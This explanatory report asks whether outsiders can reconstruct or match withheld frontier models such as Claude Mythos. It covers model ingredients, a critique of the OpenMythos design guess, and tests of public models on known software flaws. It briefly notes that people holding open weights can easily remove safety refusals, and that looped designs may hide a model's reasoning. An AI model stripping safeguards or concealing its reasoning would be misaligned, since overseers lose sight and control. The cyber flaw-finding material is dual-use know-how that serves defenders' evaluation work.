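# Who can hold powerful AI: open reconstruction of frontier models, access, concentration and defence planning

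## What a frontier model is made of, and what can be copied

A frontier model is one of the most capable artificial intelligence models at a given time. The best known, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT series, are large language models, which are programs that take in text and produce a continuation of it. This one ability lets them write software, answer questions or operate a computer. Few companies can build frontier models, and they normally sell access to a new one once they have finished testing it. In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public, largely because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Outsiders soon tried to guess how it worked, to get the same results from other models, and to build rivals that anyone can download. Whether such efforts give others the withheld capability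 depends on what a model consists of and which parts outsiders can get.

### The ingredients

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies and adds in a fixed pattern, and the last one gives a probability for every token that could come next. This pattern is called the **architecture**, and the numbers that the layers multiply by are the **weights**, or parameters. The weights start out random, so the architecture does nothing useful until the model is trained. Training runs trillions of tokens through the model and adjusts the weights a little at a time, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability.

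Some developers publish their architecture and others don't. *Kimi K3* (2026), the launch post from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, describes a model with 2.8 trillion weights in a "mixture of experts", in which the weights sit in many separate blocks and the model picks a few blocks for each token, here 16 out of 896. For Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, deeplearning.ai's report *Behold Mythos!* lists the architecture and the number of weights as undisclosed. Outsiders can estimate missing details, but their estimates can be wrong even when much of the design is public. Another deeplearning.ai report, *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, estimated that Kimi K3 uses 50 billion weights per token. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, which builds on K3 and has the same total size, TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) gives about 104 billion.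 If the two models share a design, as seems likely, the estimate was about half the actual number.

A better architecture mostly improves efficiency. Moonshot says Kimi K3 gets about 2.5 times as much out of a given amount of computing as its predecessor, Kimi K2, and credits part of the gain to better data and training recipes.

The **data** is partly public and partly for sale. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the safety document released with the announcement, says in one sentence that Anthropic used material from the public internet, datasets of both public and private origin, and examples that other models had produced. Open developers tend to disclose more. The Kimi Team's technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) gives the quantity, 15.5 trillion tokens. A newcomer can also use datasets that others have already gathered. According to the technical report *Motif 3* (2026),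 about 70% of that model's 12.5 trillion training tokens came from Nemotron, a family of datasets that the chipmaker Nvidia publishes. The mixture is harder to copy than the datasets themselves. The Motif developers began with 19 datasets, increased the number to 57, and kept changing the proportions throughout the training run.

The **training method** is the rule for adjusting the weights, the schedule, and the many tricks that keep a run on thousands of chips from failing. One common failure is a loss spike, a sudden jump in the model's error. The Kimi Team reports no loss spikes in Kimi K2's entire first training run and credits MuonClip, a new adjustment rule that it describes. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, describes its training pipeline in *GLM-5* (2026). Closed laboratories can read all of this but publish little in return. Reports also leave out what people learn only by training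 models themselves.

A model's weights come out of its training run, exist only as a file, and can't be guessed. Kimi K3's file is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), or a little over four bits per weight. Someone who knew the exact architecture of Mythos, but had nothing else, would still have to do the entire training run.

The first large training run, called pretraining, produces a model that continues text. **Post-training** then teaches it skills, habits and refusals. Much of this is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks in a practice environment, an automatic check scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every gain over GLM-5.2 to post-training, since the two models share the same base model. Z.ai reports that scores rose from 24.4 to 54.4 on ExploitBench, which tests exploiting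 software flaws, and from 77.2 to 84.5 on CyberGym, which tests finding them. The company writes that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". A public base model can therefore become much more dangerous, or more useful to defenders, without a new architecture or pretraining run.

Developers can also buy some of what post-training requires. In Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert relays industry reports that American data companies are selling to Chinese laboratories, and may be selling them the same practice environments that American developers use. He adds that the size of this trade is still very uncertain.

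The **harness** is the software around a trained model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. It is the easiest ingredient to obtain. Z.ai ran many of its GLM-5.3 tests in Claude Code, the harness that Anthropic makes for its own models. The choice of harness can matter a good deal. Moonshot warns that Kimi K3's output may become "highly unstable" if a harness fails to pass the model's earlier reasoning back to it. Published scores also vary with the test set-up. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line, Moonshot reports a score of 84.6 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, obtained in a harness called Terminus 2, while Z.ai reports 88.0 for the same model. That difference is larger than several of the gaps between rival models in either company's table.

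The last ingredient is **computing power**, which a developer needs once to train a model and then continuously to run it. It can't be copied, though anyone with enough money can in principle buy or rent it. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on systems of 64 or more linked accelerators, the specialised chips used to train and run models. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* recounts that Moonshot itself ran short of computing power and had to pause new subscriptions before it had released the weights.

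### Closed, open-weight and fully open

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) distinguishes closed models from open-weight models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The developer of a **closed model** keeps the weights private and lets people use the model only through an interface the developer controls. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an **open-weight model**. The developer of a **fully open model** also releases the training data and code, so that others could repeat the training.

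| Ingredient | Closed model | Open-weight model | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Usually secret | Published | Guess it, or use a published one |
| Data | Secret beyond a general description | Quantity and methods often published, the data itself often not | Reuse public datasets, buy more |
| Training method | Secret | Largely published | Read the reports, hire experienced people |
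| Weights | Secret | Published | Download an open model's, or train new ones |
| Post-training | Secret in its details | Published in outline | Buy practice environments, build on an open model |
| Harness | Often on sale | Often published | Buy one or write one |
| Computing power | For sale | For sale | Buy or rent it |

A model labelled "open source" may not come with everything needed to rebuild it. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that Moonshot released the weights, a detailed technical report and three pieces of its training infrastructure. That is generous by industry standards, but Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* points out that Moonshot kept the training datasets and published only its method of collecting them. Kimi K3 is therefore an open-weight model, which nobody else could rebuild from scratch. The missing data hardly matters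 to someone who only wants to use the model's capabilities, because the weights already contain what it learned in training, but it does matter to someone who wants to check what the model was trained on or train a successor independently.

A closed developer keeps control of its model after release. It can watch for misuse, ban a user, repair a safeguard or withdraw the model. According to AISI's analysis, a developer that publishes the weights gives up these options permanently. Some protections, such as a trained tendency to refuse harmful requests, remain in the published weights, but people who have the weights can often remove them easily.

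Anthropic's releases of June 2026 show how much can depend on this outer layer. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights, according to their *System Card* (2026). Fable 5 is for general use, and classifiers (small programs that scan for risky topics) pass requests about cybersecurity to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to vetted partners. If Anthropic had published the weights, every downloader would have had Mythos 5.

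### Four things people call reconstruction

In a headline, "recreating" a closed model can mean any of four activities, which supply very different ingredients.

**Guessing the design.** Soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a developer named Kye Gomez published *OpenMythos*, code for what he calls a "theoretical reconstruction" of it. The code is based on a conjecture that Mythos is a looped transformer, a model that runs the same layers several times per word. Çelebi (2026), in *OpenMythos project attempts to reconstruct Claude Mythos design*, reported at the time that it was neither a leak nor a distillation. OpenMythos supplies a candidate architecture and a script for training a small version on public web text. The source package is about 42 kilobytes, and Kimi K3's weights are some 37 million times that size. The script is set to train on 30 billion tokens, around a five-hundredth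 of the number used for Kimi K2. Running it would produce a small new model with none of Anthropic's weights.

**Reproducing the results** means trying to get other models to do something the restricted model achieved, such as finding a particular software flaw. Researchers learn nothing about how the restricted model works and obtain none of its ingredients, but they may show that weights already in circulation, with a suitable harness, are enough for that task. This can be the most urgent finding for network defenders, because attackers may already have those tools.

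**Distilling the model.** In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. The outputs are used chiefly for post-training. The developer still needs a base model, computing power and, above all, access to the model it wants to learn from. Restricting Mythos Preview to a few partners therefore denied nearly everyone legitimate access to its outputs. The general release of Fable 5 made distillation a concern again, and Anthropic added a classifier to detect attempts at it. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) lists these attempts among the requests that Fable 5 passes to the weaker model.

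How much distillation explains is disputed. Lambert grants that Chinese laboratories could use a recently published method for extracting the reasoning of frontier models, but he doubts that this is the major factor behind GLM-5.3, because outputs do not give a company practice environments, the infrastructure to run them at scale, or the skill to combine them. He gives more weight to Z.ai's expertise and speed of release, since American companies often hold a finished model for months, while Z.ai probably waits days. His argument seems sound, but it is an informed outsider's inference and doesn't show that Z.ai used no distilled data.

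**Training an equal independently.** A developer can also assemble every ingredient itself and train new weights that perform as well as the original, even with an entirely different design. Apart from theft or a change of policy at the company that holds the model, this is the only route to a full substitute, and it is by far the most expensive. Claims that a model is equal also need careful reading. Moonshot concedes that Kimi K3 trails Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall, although it leads both on some tests. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 beats Fable 5 on CyberGym, 84.5 to 83.8, but marks Fable 5's results "w/ fallback". Fable 5 hands cybersecurity work to Opus 4.8 by design, so the result is weak evidence of how GLM-5.3 compares with Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5 but not this fallback.

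### The events of 2026, and the questions they raise

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published its system card for Mythos Preview and limited the model to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software. Gomez released OpenMythos the same month. On 9 June Anthropic launched Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for vetted partners. Later in June Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which AISI judged the most cyber-capable open-weight model it had tested, some months behind the best closed ones. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and published its weights on 27 July. GLM-5.3 came next, with some test scores dated 14 August. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai delayed publishing the model's weights because of the cybersecurity risk. Z.ai later released them. By 5 November the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro were also public.

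Within seven months of Anthropic's decision, outsiders had a guess at the design of Mythos and several strong models that they could download and alter, but they did not have Mythos itself. How much this matters to them, and to anyone the models might be used against, depends on three questions. Who can obtain a capability like that of Mythos, and how soon after the first company has it? Will it stay with the few firms that can pay for the computing power, even when the weights are free? And how should an organisation prepare when it may have only months and cannot know exactly how many?

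## How to judge a reconstructed design: the case of OpenMythos

OpenMythos appeared within two weeks of Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, has a record of Kye Gomez's code from 18 April 2026, and PyPI (2026), the main Python package index, lists version 0.4.0 on 20 April. Gomez writes in a disclaimer at the top of the project page that the work rests "solely on publicly available research and speculation" and has no connection with Anthropic.

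Further down the same page, *OpenMythos*, he makes stronger claims. He writes that Mythos "almost certainly" has some learned way of stopping early, and one of his headings is "Why This Explains Mythos". Whether the code works, whether its design is good and whether Mythos shares it are separate questions, and evidence on one settles little about the others.

### The design

Most language models are transformers, which normally run each layer once per token. OpenMythos is a looped transformer. A few opening layers (the "prelude") run once and turn the text into an encoded input, *e*. A recurrent block then runs again and again on a list of numbers called the hidden state, *h*. Finally, a few closing layers (the "coda") run once and turn the last state into a prediction of the next token. Gomez gives this rule for each loop:

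`h(t+1) = A·h(t) + B·e + Transformer(h(t), e)`

h(t) is the state after *t* loops. A sets how much of the old state is kept, and B sets how much of the encoded input, *e*, is added again. The last term is what the block's own layers contribute. Adding *e* on every loop keeps the original text from fading.

Suppose the opening and closing layers together hold P weights and the recurrent block holds R. The model stores P + R weights however often it loops, because every loop uses the same R. Each use of a weight takes about two arithmetic operations per token, so computation grows linearly with the number of loops, T, to about 2(P + T·R) operations per token.

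Jokela (2026), in *Architecture Verified, Mythology Intact*, a post on the hobbyist blog TinyComputers, measured how the number of loops affects running time and memory on a home machine. The test used the smallest OpenMythos model, with 1.06 billion random weights, and an input of 128 tokens. One loop took 141 milliseconds, eight took 1,021 and sixteen took 2,071. Peak memory rose only slightly, from 6.29 to 6.44 gigabytes.

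Gomez concludes that memory does not grow with the depth of reasoning. That is true of the memory needed for the weights. But Sebastian Raschka, who has written books on building language models, points out that a model also caches intermediate attention results for every earlier token, and that each pass through a layer needs its own set. A looped model therefore needs as large a cache as an ordinary model with the same number of layer passes, and for long documents that cache can be large.

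Inside the recurrent block, Gomez uses a mixture of experts, as Kimi K3 does. A few shared experts run every time, and a router picks the rest. Since the state changes from loop to loop, the router may pick different experts on each pass, so successive loops can do different work. Gomez guesses that Mythos activates about 5% of its weights per token, but he gives no source. Users of the code can choose between two kinds of attention, the mechanism by which a token draws on earlier ones. Nothing public shows whether Mythos uses either.

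The learned stopping comes from the Universal Transformer, a looped design from 2018. On each loop, a small trained function gives every token a halting probability, and a token stops looping once its probabilities add up to a threshold. Easy tokens should therefore get fewer loops than hard ones. In Jokela's test, the mechanism saved no time. The code leaves the loop early only when every token in the batch has halted, and an untrained halting function cannot separate easy tokens from hard ones.

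Gomez lists seven sizes, from 1 billion to 1 trillion parameters, with 16 to 64 loops. These are settings in a file, and nobody has trained the large models. The depth is also less unusual than the slogan "Deeper thinking" suggests. According to Jokela, the recurrent block is a single layer, so 64 loops make the largest model about as deep as ordinary transformers, which have roughly 32 to 100 layers. Looping reuses the same layer, so the model needs fewer weights to reach that depth.

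### Keeping the loops stable

A block that enlarges the state slightly does so on every loop, and growth of 5% per loop comes to 63% after ten loops. This has made looped models hard to train. *Parcae* (Prairie, Novack and colleagues, 2026) investigates the cause by dropping the Transformer term from the update rule. This leaves h(t+1) = A·h(t) + B·e, a linear system that engineers understand well. The state settles if the largest gain in A is below 1 and can grow without limit if it is above 1. In the paper's training runs, the learned gain was 1 or more in those that failed and stayed below 1 in those that succeeded.

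Gomez took over their remedy. In his code A is a list of gains, one for each number in the state, and the model calculates them as

`A = exp(-exp(log_dt + log_A))`

Whatever values training gives log_dt and log_A, the inner exponential is positive, so the outer one has a negative exponent and the gain stays between 0 and 1. Both parameters start at zero, which gives an initial gain of exp(-1), or 0.3679. Jokela read exactly that value from a newly created model, so on this point the code matches the paper.

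The constraint clearly helps. Prairie and colleagues tried five learning rates (the size of the steps by which training changes the weights). Their looped model trained successfully at all five, while one without the constraint did so only at the lowest. But the constraint covers only the linear part of the rule, and it isn't enough to guarantee stability. Their model with 1.3 billion parameters met it, but training still became unstable after about 150,000 steps. They traced the problem to the opening layers, whose output had become enormous, and fixed it by rescaling that output before it entered the loop. Gomez doesn't mention this on his page. Anyone who trained OpenMythos at scale should expect similar problems.

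### What Jokela's tests found

Jokela forced the gain, *r*, to fixed values in the untrained model and recorded the size of the state after each loop. The first loop produced a state of size 91. Suppose that every later loop multiplies the state by r and adds roughly the same 91 again. After T loops the size is then

`91 + 91r + 91r² + … + 91r^(T-1) = 91(1 - r^T)/(1 - r)`

When r is exactly 1, the sum is simply 91 times T. After eight loops the formula comes very close to what Jokela measured.

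| Gain r | Size by the formula | Size measured |
|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | 144 | 144 |
| 0.9 | 518 | 517 |
| 1.0 | 728 | 726 |
| 1.2 | 1,501 | 1,498 |
| 1.5 | 4,482 | 4,476 |
| 2.0 | 23,205 | 23,232 |

With a gain of 0.37, each old contribution shrinks quickly, and the total levels off at 91/(1 - 0.37), which is about 144. With a gain of 2, the state roughly doubles on every loop after the first few. The formula fits this well partly because the weights are random and the block adds much the same thing each time. In a trained model, the block would respond to the state, and the formula would be less accurate.

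Jokela also checked whether the loops change the untrained model's output. The model's top prediction after one loop matched its prediction after sixteen loops at 35% of the positions in the text. Agreement rose to 73% after three loops and 96% after twelve, so the output changes with looping and then settles. This follows from a gain of 0.37, though, and since a model with random weights predicts nothing useful, the result can't show that extra loops produce better answers.

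In a further test, Jokela trained three tiny models for 300 steps on random tokens, at a deliberately high learning rate. One kept the constraint from Gomez's formula, while the other two learned the gain freely, starting from 0.368 and 0.95. The constrained model kept training. In the other two, the gradients (the signals used to adjust the weights) fell to zero within 20 steps, and the loss stayed at 6.238.

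Jokela blames gains above 1. This fits the model that started at 0.95, whose largest gain was still 1.19 at the end, but not the other model, whose training also failed even though the highest gain Jokela lists for it is about 0.75. The frozen loss is also ambiguous, because it equals the natural logarithm of 512, the number of possible tokens, and no model can do better than that on average if the tokens are truly random. Removing the constraint broke training in this set-up, but something other than an excessive gain must have contributed in at least one case. The runs on real text by Prairie and colleagues are much better evidence for the condition.

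Gomez says users can add loops after training to solve harder problems. Jokela made the most useful discovery by accident, when requesting 24 loops from a model configured for 16 crashed the program. The design includes a small learned adjustment for each loop, stored in a table with as many rows as the configured maximum, so loop 17 has no entry. Raising the limit means enlarging the table and training again. One example on Gomez's page configures four loops and then tries to run eight, which should fail for the same reason unless he has since changed the code. Another refers to a 7-billion-parameter version that isn't among the sizes he lists.

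Even without that ceiling, raising the loop count may not help much. Prairie and colleagues trained their main models with an average of eight loops, and found that the gains flattened out at about the loop count used in training. *[Day 8] Pushing Looped Transformers Beyond Addition*, a hobbyist's diary of experiments, starts from a similar finding with a tiny OpenMythos-style model of 3.4 million parameters, which did addition best at the loop count it was trained on. Raschka relays some contrary evidence from Huginn, an earlier looped model, which kept improving with more loops on mathematics and programming tests but levelled off after about eight on a test of common sense.

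Jokela concludes that running the code teaches a good deal about looped transformers and "exactly nothing" about Mythos. This is right, and more testing would not change it. An experiment on OpenMythos can compare the code with Gomez's description or with the Parcae paper, but comparing it with Mythos would require information that only Anthropic has.

### The claim that 770 million parameters match 1.3 billion

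Gomez supports the design with a striking number. At 770 million parameters, he writes, a looped model reaches the quality of an ordinary transformer with 1.3 billion, "trained on the same data". The number comes from Prairie and colleagues, who trained both models. In their blog post Prairie and colleagues use the word "matches" in the summary and "almost" further down. The paper gives the details:

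| | Looped model, 770 million | Ordinary transformer, 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Layers stored | 18 | 24 |
| Layer passes per token | 60 | 24 |
| Training tokens | 61.6 billion | 104 billion |
| Core score (higher is better) | 25.07 | 25.45 |
| Core-Extended score (higher is better) | 15.19 | 15.90 |
| Perplexity on unseen text (lower is better) | 12.49 | 11.95 |

Core is an average over standard tests of language, knowledge and simple reasoning, and Core-Extended adds more tests. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. The two models score nearly the same on Core, with a difference not much larger than the variation between repeated evaluations. The larger model does better on Core-Extended and perplexity.

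"The same data" means the same collection of web pages, but the looped model was trained on about 40% fewer tokens, which makes its result more impressive. It also does more computation per token. Its layers are narrower than the larger model's, but it runs 60 of them instead of 24, so the computation in the layers is about 1.7 times as much. The looped design therefore saves memory but takes more computing time, which could suit a phone better than a data centre that is short of chips.

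This was also the best of several results. Prairie and colleagues calculated how much their looped model closed the gap between an ordinary model and the next size up. At 770 million parameters, it closed 87.5% of the gap on Core and 58.2% on Core-Extended, but at 140 million it closed only 23.3% on Core.

A fairer test of the architecture gives both kinds of model the same training computation. When Prairie and colleagues did this, the models without loops scored higher on Core with the least computation, and the looped models scored higher with the most (20.1 against 18.1 for models with 370 million parameters). Raschka describes a larger comparison from September 2026, called SMELT, which used models with up to 54 billion parameters. Its researchers matched computation, parameters and cache as closely as they could, and estimated that looped models need 6.8% to 18% less training computation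 to reach the same prediction error.

A saving of that size would interest any company that trains large models, but it is far less than a doubling and would leave an imitator paying nearly the whole cost of a frontier training run. Gomez nevertheless applies the 770-million figure to Mythos and writes that the model could be "dramatically more parameter-efficient than it appears". Anthropic has never published Mythos's parameter count, so there is no apparent size to compare with.

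### Is Mythos a looped model?

TechBriefly's *OpenMythos project claims Claude Mythos is a recurrent depth transformer* (2026) reported that Anthropic had released no technical paper on Mythos when Gomez published his code. The guess about the model's design came from social media. Blockchain News' *Claude Mythos vs Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4* (2026) cites a 12 April post that linked Mythos to a paper on looped models from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok.

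The most concrete argument for looping comes from GraphWalks, a test in which a model must follow connections step by step through a network described in a very long prompt. *What Does It Mean for a Model to 'Think'?* (Wang, 2026) reports that on one of the hardest versions, Mythos scored 80% and Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, scored 38.7%. A looped model ought to be good at repeating one operation many times, so the jump is consistent with looping. Wang still calls the idea speculation. A bigger model, or one with better training on long documents, could have produced the same jump.

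Gomez's other arguments are weaker. He writes that Mythos "feels qualitatively different" on novel questions, handles problems with many steps, and can be inconsistent in recalling facts, and he links each trait to research on looped models. Some of this research is solid. Raschka describes experiments in which looping improved multi-step mathematics but barely changed the amount of stored knowledge, so a looped model might well be better at reasoning than at recall. But Gomez cites no measurements of these traits in Mythos, and inconsistent recall is common in language models of every design. He also cites a proof that a looped model can imitate step-by-step reasoning internally, with one loop for each step, but this doesn't show that Anthropic built such a model.

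All of these arguments use behaviour as evidence of design, but many designs can produce the same behaviour. The arguments would be stronger if someone identified a pattern of successes and failures that looped models show and ordinary models of similar strength do not, and then found it in Mythos. Gomez has not done this. His guess may still be correct, since looping is an active research topic and Anthropic's staff will certainly know of it, but little else supports it.

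### Astra, and the looped models anyone can download

There is better evidence that OpenAI, one of Anthropic's rivals, uses recurrent depth. In September 2026, about two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the news outlet The Information reported, citing inside sources, that the model uses the technique. According to the report, recurrent depth hides some or all of the model's reasoning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that this was "confused reporting" and that the depth of computation in the company's current models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

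Pachocki neither confirmed nor denied that Astra loops. His figure would fit either a stack of ordinary depth that runs twice or one with up to twice as many layers that runs once. Raschka thinks it "highly likely" that Astra loops in some form, but credits its performance mainly to better training methods and data. In a shorter note, he calls looping "just a tiny architectural tweak" and says it does not by itself suppress the reasoning a model writes out. Running more layers before each word does hide some of the model's work, but so does making an ordinary model bigger.

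If Raschka is right about Astra, looping works at the frontier, which makes it somewhat more believable that Anthropic uses it too. But the report concerns OpenAI, and there is no comparable insider report or chief scientist's statement about Mythos.

Several looped models were already public by then. The figures for Huginn, Ouro and Nanbeige 4.2 come from Raschka, and those for Parcae come from its software page.

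| Model | Parameters | Layers stored | Layer passes per token | Trained weights public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 3.5 billion | 8 | 132 at 32 loops | Yes |
| Ouro-Thinking | 2.6 billion | 48 | 192 | Yes |
| Nanbeige 4.2 | 3 billion | 22 | 44 | Yes |
| Parcae, largest | 1.3 billion | 24 | 80 | Yes |
| OpenMythos, smallest | 1.06 billion | One looped layer and a few others | Up to 16 loops, plus the others | No |

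Huginn, from 2025, is the model closest to OpenMythos. It has two opening layers, four that loop and two closing ones, and it feeds the encoded input back in on every loop. Its developers varied the number of loops at random during training so that users could choose the number later. Ouro, from ByteDance, runs its whole stack four times. It has a learned exit, but Raschka notes that the released code calculates all four passes before choosing an output, so the exit saves no time in practice. Nanbeige 4.2 uses two passes because a third improved the model only slightly while making training slower and less stable.

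Anyone who wants to study or use looping can therefore start from an already trained model. None of the four comes close to Mythos in ability. They are far smaller, and their developers spent far less on them.

### A checklist for similar projects

People will probably publish reconstructions of the next restricted model too. Four questions are enough to sort most of these reconstructions, and a reader can usually answer the questions from the project page in a few minutes.

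1. Are there trained weights? OpenMythos has none, so there is nothing to use. SandyResearch's *Parcae* page, by contrast, offers four trained models for download.
2. Has anyone finished a training run and described it? Gomez supplies a script for a 3-billion-parameter model but no record of a completed run. A good account includes the failures, as the Parcae paper does.
3. Are there benchmark results, and what was the comparison? Gomez reports none for OpenMythos, and the best number on his page belongs to a different model. Where results exist, check whether the rival had the same number of parameters, the same data and the same computation, because a project can match one of these and lose badly on another.
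4. What links the design to the original? A publication by the developer would settle the matter, and consistent reports from insiders would count for something. Similar behaviour, such as finding the same software flaws, counts for little.

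## How to test whether other models reproduce the results

Someone defending a network can mostly ignore a model's design, since an attacker needs only a model that finds usable flaws. If models that anyone can buy or download fail to find the flaws that Mythos found, Anthropic's restriction on Mythos is keeping a capability from attackers, at least for a while. If those models do find the flaws, the restriction is keeping much less from attackers, and defenders can use the same models.

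Outsiders can test this because Anthropic described a handful of the flaws in detail after developers had fixed them. Two that come up often are a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, which copied data from the network into a space that could be too small for it, and a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a related system known for its security, which appears only when several conditions coincide. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a penetration tester (someone paid to break into systems to find their weaknesses), notes that Anthropic called the first "relatively straightforward" and the second "quite subtle". These examples are a small sample that Anthropic chose. According to Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* (2026), over 99% of the thousands of serious flaws that Anthropic mentioned were still secret in April.

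### What a fair test needs

Mythos started with very little guidance. According to Anthropic's account, quoted in the penetration tester's essay, the model received an isolated copy of the program with its source code and a paragraph that amounted to a request to find a security vulnerability. Vidoc Security adds, from the same account, that the model first ranked files by how promising they looked, many attempts ran in parallel, and a second pass filtered out weak findings. Mythos therefore also depended on a harness, but the harness didn't tell it where the flaws were.

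A fair test gives other models the same start: the whole program, no hints and a comparable budget. It uses flaws that became public after the models' training data ended, and it runs each model several times. It includes repaired versions of the faulty code and counts every wrong report. It scores finding a flaw separately from exploiting it. None of the tests described here does all of this, and their results differ largely because they left out different parts.

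### Pointing the model at the flaw

Two security companies published results within days of Anthropic's announcement. One was AISLE, which sells a system for finding and fixing flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its chief scientist, Stanislav Fort, cut the faulty functions out of FreeBSD and OpenBSD and gave them to eight small or cheap models, most of them open-weight, in a single request without tools. The other, Vidoc Security, also sells a flaw-finding product. It tested two closed models that anyone could pay to use, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, in an open-source harness. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, followed on 17 April with a test of five models. Its *Needles and haystacks* (2026) compared what they found in a whole file with what they found in the single faulty function.

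| Test | What each model received | Runs per model | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fort | The faulty function, with hints | 1 | 8 of 8 models | 1 model in full, another in part |
| Vidoc Security | The faulty file, in chunks chosen by the model | 3 | Both models, every run | Opus 4.6 in 3 of 3 runs, GPT-5.4 in none |
| Semgrep, function | The faulty function | 8 | All 24 runs of the three closed models | In full in at most 4 of 40 runs |
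| Semgrep, file | The whole faulty file | 8 | Main finding in 2 of 40 runs | Main finding in 1 of 40 runs |

Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in every Vidoc Security run but in none of Semgrep's eight runs on the whole file. The companies scored answers differently, but the most likely explanation is the way Vidoc Security split the file. In Vidoc Security's tests, the model first wrote a plan that divided the file into chunks, and a separate agent then examined each one. In the FreeBSD case there were 42 chunks, and the thirtieth was the faulty function. One agent therefore examined little besides that function, much as in Semgrep's easier test, although nobody had picked it out for the model.

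Any defender can automate this splitting, so it is a legitimate method. But someone at Vidoc Security chose the right file, and the company doesn't report how many false findings the other 41 chunks produced. Results in its three remaining cases were mixed. Both models found a flaw in how the cryptography library Botan decides which certificates to trust, in all three runs. Neither fully found the flaw in FFmpeg, which processes video, or the one in wolfSSL, another cryptography library. The closest wolfSSL run flagged a missing check in the right place but got its purpose wrong. Scanning a file cost less than $30.

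Fort's first test provides the least evidence about whether models can find flaws on their own, because the OpenBSD prompt directed them to the arithmetic on which the flaw depends. Even with that hint, only GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, fully explained the flaw. Qwen3 32B called the code "robust". Fort acknowledges the hints and calls the results an upper bound on what the models would do in an autonomous scan. People who cited the post as proof that Mythos was nothing special often omitted this caveat.

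### Counting false alarms

Searching code for flaws is harder than recognising them because nearly all code is sound. In an invented example, a detector catches 90% of faulty functions and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. It is run over 10,000 functions, 10 of which are faulty. It flags 9 of the 10, along with about 500 of the 9,990 clean functions, so fewer than 2% of its warnings are real. If each warning takes half an hour to check, finding those nine flaws takes more than 250 hours of skilled work. For half the warnings to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09%.

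A test that shows models only faulty code can't measure their false-alarm rate. After a reader found that a small model still reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD function, Fort ran six models three times each on both versions. They flagged the faulty version in all 18 runs, but they also flagged the repaired version in 12 of 18. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, a discussion of Fort's post, called this "terrible specificity". The two versions are almost identical, so ordinary clean code should cause fewer false alarms, but two-thirds is still far above 0.09%.

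Fort argued that the surrounding system must catch such errors, and built one in *System Over Model* to test the idea. A cheap model writes a briefing on each file, searches the file for flaws, and then reviews every finding over several rounds. Across six models, the system found the FreeBSD flaw in 13 of 18 runs and wrongly reported it in the repaired file only once.

Fort then ran the scanner over the whole core of FreeBSD, about 35,000 files, with a very small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-nano. Hundreds of findings survived the automatic review. Fort checked the 30 to 40 that ranked highest, with help from coding assistants, and reported several real bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one of them, and the security team was still investigating a possible memory flaw about 26 years old. The model fees for all the scans and tests came to less than $100, not counting the time people spent checking.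 The FreeBSD scan is better evidence than any reproduction that small models can find flaws nobody has pointed out to them. But Fort doesn't say how many of the checked findings were false, and nobody had established how severe any of the bugs were.

The false-alarm rate of Mythos's own unfiltered output isn't public either. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, the security writer Bruce Schneier argues that without it the showcased successes may not be representative. According to the penetration tester's essay, Schneier also advises AISLE, but his objection is sound regardless. Companies that tried Mythos and its rivals still needed people to sort the results, and Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that they consistently did best with experienced researchers who could tell exploitable flaws from noise.

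### One run is not enough

Fort reports finding the FreeBSD flaw only in tests on the file that contains it, and argues that a larger scan would give the same result because the scanner treats each file separately. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar checked this by running the scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models that fit on one consumer graphics card.

Both models seemed to fail. Google's Gemma 4 31B produced 157 candidates, of which 30 passed review. The author read all 30 and found one real defect, unrelated to the flaw from Anthropic's announcement. On that flaw, Gemma had described a safety check that the code doesn't contain. GPT-OSS-20b did detect the flaw, but its three reviews were "uncertain", "valid" and "uncertain", so the scanner dropped it.

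The author then repeated the tests on the faulty file. Gemma found the flaw in all 17 further scans, and GPT-OSS-20b's finding survived review in 11 of 14 tries. The first run alone was therefore misleading about both models.

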